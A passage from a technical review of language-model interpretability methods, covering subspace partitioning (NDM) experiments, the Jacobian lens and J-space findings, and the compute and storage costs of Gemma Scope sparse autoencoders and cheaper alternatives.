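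They measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if every block has the same effect and about 0.92 if one of the 13 blocks has the entire effect. A large block could score well just by containing most of the information, so they also calculated the coefficient after dividing each effect by the block's dimension, and again after dividing by its variance. The last column averages all three versions over the five tests, while the other columns show the unadjusted version.

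| Method | Previous token | Name position, layer 6 | Name position, layer 8 | Repeated name | Start year | Average, all versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rotation | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Principal components | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| "Feature" baseline | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| NDM | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

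The "Feature" baseline builds subspaces from an SAE, using a method adapted from Engels and colleagues. It groups latents with similar decoder directions and reconstructs activations from one group at a time. The main directions of variation in each group's reconstructions become a subspace. Each later group can use only directions perpendicular to the subspaces already chosen.

This baseline did better than NDM on two of the unadjusted tests, but dividing the scores by dimension put NDM ahead on both, by 0.70 to 0.39 on the name's position at layer 8 and by 0.55 to 0.31 on the repeated name. The baseline had probably put this information into large blocks with a lot of other information.

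The 0.71 average somewhat overstates NDM's performance, because Huang and Hahn tried 24 settings and chose the best one using the same five tests. But the average over all 24 was 0.63, and 22 of them beat 0.56, the best result from several versions of the baseline. NDM's advantage over the baseline is therefore unlikely to come from the choice of setting alone.

A partition depends on the text used to collect activations as well as on the model. The same settings scored 0.71 with MiniPile but 0.61 with OpenWebText, which is less varied and resembles GPT-2's training data.

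These tests all replace part of an activation vector, so they could be open to the counterexample by Makelov and colleagues, in which an edit activates a normally inactive component. Huang and Hahn argue that NDM would avoid the kind of split that example requires, because the two blocks would share a lot of information. They also chose the rotation without looking at the effects of any edits, though they used those effects to choose the settings.

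### What the blocks contain

To interpret a block, Huang and Hahn took an activation vector, searched for other tokens whose activations were similar within that block, and looked for what the tokens had in common. After layer 4 of GPT-2 small, one block grouped tokens by the previous token, another by position in the text, and another by topic. Replacing the previous-token block changed the model's answer score by 3.60, compared with 0.03 for the block with the next largest effect.

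The same kind of information usually appeared in the same block across different texts. This saves work compared with an SAE, where someone has to find and label each latent separately. The block that contained the start year at layer 9 had a more general role, because it also held other words the model had copied from earlier in the text.

The separation was far from complete. Five of the 11 blocks after layer 4 contained slightly different information about the most recent tokens. Another block recorded whether an uncommon token had appeared before, but otherwise encoded the current token. Huang and Hahn suspect that this block mixes two subspaces that better training might separate.

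They found no clear meaning for two blocks after layer 4 and four of the 13 after layer 9. At layer 8, almost all the activations in one block pointed in the same direction, which made the block hard to interpret. Yet this block had the largest effect in the test of the name's position. So a block that affects the output may still be hard for a person to label.

### Context against stored knowledge

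Huang and Hahn also applied NDM to one layer each of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B. They gave the models texts such as "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature", followed later by "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in". A model can complete the second sentence by copying "Literature" from the context or recalling "Physics" from its training. Qwen gave the answer from the context about 60% of the time.

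To disrupt stored knowledge, they replaced both mentions of Planck with an invented name. To disrupt copying, they replaced only the first mention, so that the name in the final sentence no longer matched an earlier one. They then copied single blocks from these altered runs into the original run.

In Qwen, replacing one 256-dimensional block with its values from the run without stored knowledge made the model always choose the context answer. Using the block's values from the run that disrupted copying did not change how often the model chose the stored answer. A 64-dimensional block showed the opposite pattern. Gemma also had blocks that mattered mainly for one kind of knowledge, but blocks from simpler partitions, such as random rotations, tended to affect both.

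This is evidence that the two processes use partly separate subspaces, but it doesn't show what those subspaces contain. For example, a block could record that a name is repeated and still affect only copying. Nobody had traced the full circuits in these models, so Huang and Hahn could not check each block against a known answer as they did in GPT-2.

The smallest blocks in all these experiments were also too large for some variables. GPT-2's had 32 dimensions, Qwen's 64 and Gemma's 72, so a simple property such as positive or negative sentiment would have to share a block with something else. Related properties are likely to end up in the same block. A city's country determines its continent, so NDM might merge the two because their mutual information is high, even if the model can use them separately. Huang and Hahn suggest a hierarchy of subspaces, but an early version that repeatedly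 split blocks did no better and took longer to train.

### A small part with a large effect on the output

NDM splits a vector according to how its parts vary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) describes a method that instead splits vectors according to their effect on the model's output.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change in a layer's activation vector h changes the final layer's vectors at the same token and later ones. Averaging over 1,000 texts gives a matrix for each layer:

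J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

Multiplying J by the table that turns final vectors into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving h along the direction for "rugby" makes the model more likely to output "rugby", immediately or later. The averaging is meant to remove effects specific to one text.

There are more J-lens directions than dimensions, so unrestricted combinations of them could probably produce any activation vector. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of vectors that can be made by combining a few J-lens directions, usually at most 25, with non-negative strengths. Unlike NDM's blocks, the J-space is not a subspace, because the sum of two vectors in it may require too many directions.

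They then tested how much a concept's J-space part matters in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each concept, they took the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. The best combination of 16 J-lens directions explained a median of only 6–7% of the resulting vector's variance.

In the main test, they asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced the chosen item with another, for example soccer with rugby. They counted the swap as successful if the new item was among the model's five most likely outputs, even if it wasn't the final answer.

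| What they swapped | New item in the top five |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions themselves | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

When they also prevented the remainder from changing the relevant J-lens readings in later layers, its success rate fell to zero. This suggests that even the remainder's small effect on the answer went through the J-space.

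Every edit in the comparison was the same size, although the J-space part of a typical concept vector is only about a quarter as long as the whole vector. The experiment therefore shows that changes in this part are unusually effective for their size, but not how much each part contributes at its normal strength. Some of that effectiveness is expected, because Gurnee and colleagues chose the J-lens directions for their effect on the output.

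The remainder still matters for other behaviour. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues discuss an experiment in which the model reads a Spanish passage and the experimenters swap "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked, the model says the passage is in French and gives "Bonjour" as the word for hello. But if it continues the passage, it keeps writing in Spanish. The model must therefore also represent the language outside the J-space, in a form it uses for ordinary writing.

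In the same commentary, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, reports that he independently replicated the core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, though some of his results were less clear-cut. In Claude's middle layers, swapping an intermediate step in a chain of facts, such as the country in a question about its capital, was more effective than swapping the final answer, but in some of the Qwen prompts he examined, the two swaps worked about equally well.

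Nanda expects the J-lens to help suggest hypotheses, but also to miss concepts and produce false positives. Each of its directions corresponds to a single token, so it may miss a number such as twenty-two in a model that splits numbers into single-digit tokens. He also expects errors to matter more when editing activations than when reading them, because removing an imperfect direction leaves part of the concept behind and disturbs other information.

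The GPT-2 experiments show a similar mismatch between a block's variance and its effect on the output. The block containing the start year accounted for only about 4% of the variance at layer 9, while the two blocks with the most variance together accounted for 40%. Replacing either of those two lowered the probability of a valid year by only about one percentage point.

Methods that judge a split by how well it reconstructs activations can overlook the loss of the J-space part. This part never accounted for more than 10% of the total variance in Claude's activations, so a reconstruction could omit it entirely and still explain 90% of the variance.

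## What it costs to decompose a whole model: Gemma Scope and cheaper methods

Most of the experiments described so far decomposed only one layer of a network, or a few. A researcher who wants to follow a computation from input to output has to decompose every layer, which means repeating the work dozens of times. Google DeepMind did this for two language models in 2024 and published enough figures to show how the resources were used.

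### More than 400 dictionaries

In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained JumpReLU SAEs on every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and on three layers of the 27B model, and released the weights publicly. In each layer of the two smaller models, they decomposed the combined output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after both. These models have 26 and 42 layers, for 204 places in total. They trained SAEs of two sizes at most places, and of seven sizes, from 16,384 to about a million latents, at one residual-stream layer in each of these two models.

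That comes to more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 including versions with different sparsity, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Training them took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. Google DeepMind (2024) also gave the total as about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, not counting the compute used to generate the larger model's predictions that Gemma learned to imitate.

The two figures are consistent. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, and training takes about six operations per weight per token, so 20% of its compute is about 6.3×10²² operations. Gemma 2 9B trained on 8 trillion tokens, and 15% of its compute is about 6.5×10²² operations. Training the SAEs therefore took much less compute than training the larger of the two models they decompose. Training a weight-sparse transformer, by contrast, takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute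 as training an ordinary one.

### Operations per token

An SAE with D latents on a representation of width m has about 2mD weights, half in the encoder and half in the decoder. For each token, training takes about two operations per weight to compute the reconstruction and four more to compute the updates. Gemma 2 2B has m = 2,304 and 2.6 billion weights, and running it without training takes about two operations per weight for each token.

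| Step | Operations per token |
|---|---|
| Running Gemma 2 2B | 5.2×10⁹ |
| Training an SAE with 16,384 latents | 4.5×10⁸ |
| Training an SAE with 65,536 latents | 1.8×10⁹ |
| Training an SAE with 1,048,576 latents | 2.9×10¹⁰ |
| The same million-latent SAE, skipping inactive latents | 4.8×10⁹ |

Training the smallest SAE therefore takes less than a tenth as much compute as producing its training data, while training the largest takes more than five times as much as producing the data.

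The last row gives the operation count with sparse computation. If only 100 latents are active on a token, the decoder can skip the others, and the encoder weights of inactive latents need no update. But the encoder still has to compute a value for every latent to determine which are active. That takes 2mD operations instead of 12mD, a sixth as many. The actual speedup is smaller because, as with weight-sparse transformers, chips are slower at sparse computation.

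The dense formula gives about 1.2×10²² operations for one SAE of each kind in the Gemma Scope release. Each kind has about five sparsity levels on average, which brings the total to about 5.8×10²², close to the published figure. If every kind had the same number of sparsity levels, roughly half of the total comes from the 126 SAEs with 131,072 latents on Gemma 2 9B, and about 30% comes from the only six kinds with a million latents.

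### Storing activations instead of recomputing them

Sending 16 billion tokens through both smaller models takes about 3.7×10²⁰ operations, less than 1% of the total. The share is low because one run of a model produces activations for every layer, and many SAEs can then train on the same vectors. For 78 SAEs of 16,384 latents, one for each place in Gemma 2 2B, running the model adds about 15% to the compute needed to train them. If each SAE needed its own run, running the model would take more than ten times as much compute as training the SAEs.

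Reusing activations requires storing them. At 32-bit precision, 8 billion vectors from one place in Gemma 2 9B fill about 100 tebibytes, and the whole project stored about 20 pebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues calculate that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days is usually at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. Storage also lets researchers change their settings and retrain. Lieberum and colleagues prefer regeneration when disk space is limited, when the disks are slow, or when researchers know all their settings in advance and could train every SAE during a single run of the model.

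Reading the data fast enough is a separate problem. Training an SAE with 131,072 latents on eight of Google's TPU v3 chips took 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 vectors, so 8 billion tokens take about a day. For Gemma 2 9B, whose vectors have 3,584 entries, each SAE must read 1.3 gigabytes of data per second at that speed. Lieberum and colleagues therefore set up servers that read each piece of data once and passed it to several training jobs. The jobs ran at different speeds, so they did not all receive the same data in the same order, which makes comparisons between the resulting SAEs slightly less reliable.

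### Gemma Scope 2 and latents that span layers

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The project stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the first Gemma Scope, and trained over a trillion parameters in total. In December 2025 the company believed this was the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab.

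In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs and transcoders with about 16,000 and 256,000 latents at every layer, and SAEs with up to a million latents at four layers of each model. They also trained models whose latents span several layers, which take much more compute.

In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, so with the same number of latents at each layer, the decoder needs 26 + 25 + … + 1 = 351 blocks of weights, compared with 26 for separate transcoders. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models. For all five sizes, they trained crosscoders on four selected layers, which need ten blocks.

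Sparse computation helps more here than in a single-layer SAE because most of the weights are in the decoder. McDougall and colleagues report that sparse computation made the number of operations grow roughly linearly with the number of layers instead of quadratically. The number of weights still grows quadratically, so they had to split the decoder across many chips.

McDougall and colleagues also saved time by starting the multi-layer models from trained single-layer SAEs. Joining the SAEs together produced many duplicate latents, because a feature that persists in the residual stream gets a latent at each layer. So they went through the layers in order, and each time they chose a latent, they excluded the most similar one in each later layer. The decoder directions of one crosscoder stayed fairly close to their starting values throughout training. They take this as a sign that the starting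 values were good, but it could also mean that training could not easily move the directions away from those values.

A few SAEs went through a final stage of training that penalised changes in the model's predictions as well as reconstruction error. This stage can't rely on stored activations because it requires running the later layers of the language model forwards and backwards on every token, so it was kept short.

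### What a larger dictionary buys

In Leo Gao and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 small, which Shi and colleagues summarise, the part of the error that a larger dictionary can reduce was proportional to D^(−0.26), where D is the number of latents in the dictionary. Halving that part therefore takes about 14 times as many latents.

The compute needed to halve the reducible error depends on the number of training tokens. If that number stays fixed, compute is proportional to the number of latents, D, and halving the error takes 14 times as much compute. In Gemma Scope, the million-latent SAEs trained on four times as many tokens as those with 16,384 latents, so 64 times as many latents took 256 times as much compute. If tokens keep growing in proportion to D^(1/3), the reducible error falls only as compute^(−0.2), and halving it takes about 35 times as much compute. This estimate combines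 an exponent from one model with a training schedule from another, so it is only a rough guide.

According to the curve that Engels and colleagues fitted to Gemma 2 9B, increasing the number of latents from 16,384 to a million reduces unexplained variance by about nine percentage points. Training with a million latents takes 256 times as much compute on the Gemma Scope schedule.

### Fewer dictionaries or cheaper encoders

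*Group-SAE* (2024) reduces training compute by using one SAE for each group of neighbouring layers, since their residual stream activations are similar. Dividing 26 layers into five groups would cut training compute about fivefold, provided each SAE trains on as many tokens as before. However, the same D latents then have to represent both the features common to all layers in a group and those found in only one.

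Transfer trains a separate SAE for each layer but starts from the trained weights of a neighbouring layer's SAE, which reduces the number of tokens needed. The reduction depends on how similar the layers are. SAEs that start from the same dictionary can have matching latents for that reason alone, so a match between two layers would be weak evidence that the model uses the same features in both. Lamsiyah and colleagues say that researchers using layer transfer, shared dictionaries or routing still need to establish what structure carries over from one place to another.

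There is firmer evidence that SAEs transfer between versions of a model. Lieberum and colleagues tested SAEs from the base version of Gemma 2 9B on answers written by its chat version. Replacing the chat model's activations with the base SAEs' reconstructions raised its loss only slightly more than using SAEs trained on the chat model itself, though the base SAEs explained less of the variance. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that chat training adds some new features that have little effect on predicting the next token. Those may be the features that a safety researcher wants to find, so the small difference in loss is only partly reassuring. For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues trained the base SAEs further on conversations.

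Other designs reduce the compute each SAE needs by changing the encoder, which accounts for most of the compute once the decoder skips inactive latents. A Switch SAE divides the dictionary into experts, as in a mixture-of-experts model, and a router sends each activation vector to only one of them. With a million latents divided among 32 experts, the encoder needs about 1.5×10⁸ operations per token instead of 4.8×10⁹, but all the weights still have to fit in memory.

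The main drawback of a Switch SAE is that its experts duplicate features. Suppose 5,000 features occur in every kind of text. Each of the 32 experts needs its own copy of them, which takes 160,000 latents in total, so the dictionary can represent about 15% fewer distinct features than it has latents. Someone looking for every instance of one of these features would also have to find all 32 copies.

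A Kronecker-factored encoder computes two short lists of numbers and combines every entry of one with every entry of the other. Two lists of 16 produce 256 latents, so the encoder computes 32 numbers instead of 256. For a million latents, the same eightfold reduction cuts the encoder's work from 4.8×10⁹ operations per token to 6×10⁸.

In exchange, the latents can no longer vary independently. Suppose the encoder multiplies entries and both lists are (2, 1). The four latents are then 4, 2, 2 and 1. No values of the two lists can switch on the first and last latents while leaving the middle two off. Keeping only the two largest latents doesn't help, because the last one is the smallest and gets dropped. This restriction is reasonable if features are combinations of simpler parts, such as a language and a topic. If two unrelated features share a group, the encoder has to make errors on inputs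 that contain both.

### Paying to find out whether it worked

Testing SAEs also takes a lot of compute. Shi and colleagues report that the eight SAEBench measures take about 110 minutes for an SAE with 16,000 latents on one Nvidia RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, after 152 minutes of one-time setup. At that rate, testing 2,000 SAEs would take five months on that card. For the chess and Othello models, where researchers already know what to look for, a test takes less than five minutes.

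In his audit of SAEBench, Chanin trained 16 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B in about 84 hours on an Nvidia H100. Evaluating the 244 versions saved during training took another 500 to 650 hours, or two to three hours each. He estimates that the whole project, including exploratory runs, used two to three times as much compute as the experiments he reports.

Few people need to evaluate an SAE 28 times during training, but comparing similar designs takes repeated runs because many scores are noisy. Halving the noise in an average takes four times as many runs. Small laboratories can save most of the training cost by downloading Gemma Scope, but they still have to pay for the tests.

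### What the other methods cost

Training a single disentangling VAE takes little compute, since the images are small and the codes have around ten latents. Comparing methods takes much more, because the random seed affects results so much that a fair comparison of even two methods needs dozens of runs. Locatello and colleagues' study of more than 12,000 models took about 2.5 GPU-years on Nvidia P100 chips, or a little under two hours per model.

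The helper network in a mutual-information penalty has to adapt as the codes change, so training often alternates between several updates to the helper and one to the main network. If the helper is as large as the main network and gets five updates for each of the main network's, training takes about six times as much computation as it would without the penalty. β-TCVAE avoids this extra computation because it needs no helper. A smaller helper or fewer helper updates would also save computation, but would make it easier for the main network to lower the penalty without lowering the mutual information.

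Subspace splitting trains far fewer weights than an SAE. For GPT-2 small, Huang and Hahn's rotation is a 768 by 768 matrix with about 590,000 weights, while an SAE with 16,384 latents has 25 million. But each training step searches for nearest neighbours among up to 410,000 vectors. If the program rotates all of them afresh, a step takes about 5.6×10¹¹ operations, mostly for the rotation, which is close to the 6.2×10¹¹ for one SAE training step on a batch of 4,096 vectors. The number of operations for the rotation also grows with the square of the model's width, so the method needs much more compute on larger models.

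These figures are not comparable enough to rank the methods by the computing resources they need. Shi and colleagues warn that published figures for SAEs come from different hardware and different numbers of tokens, and the problem is worse when comparing different methods. GPU-years on a P100 and hours on an H100 measure time on very different chips. Operation counts leave out memory, storage and the time chips spend waiting. For example, one of Chanin's larger SAEs took about 12 hours to train on 1.5 billion tokens, although an H100 at full speed could do the arithmetic, including running Gemma, in under three hours.

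A supervised probe takes so much less compute that these differences hardly matter. On Gemma 2 2B, it has 2,304 weights and a bias. Running the model on 10,000 labeled passages of 100 tokens each would take about 5×10¹⁵ operations, and training the probe would add almost nothing. Training the smallest Gemma Scope SAE took about 1.8×10¹⁸ operations, roughly 350 times as many, not counting those needed to generate the activations it was trained on.

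The probe covers only one concept, though, while the SAE has 16,384 latents. If every concept needed new passages, the SAE would take less compute than separate probes after about 350 concepts. If the same passages can carry many labels, extra probes take little extra compute to train, and most of the work is labelling. An SAE only postpones that work, because someone still has to figure out what its latents mean.
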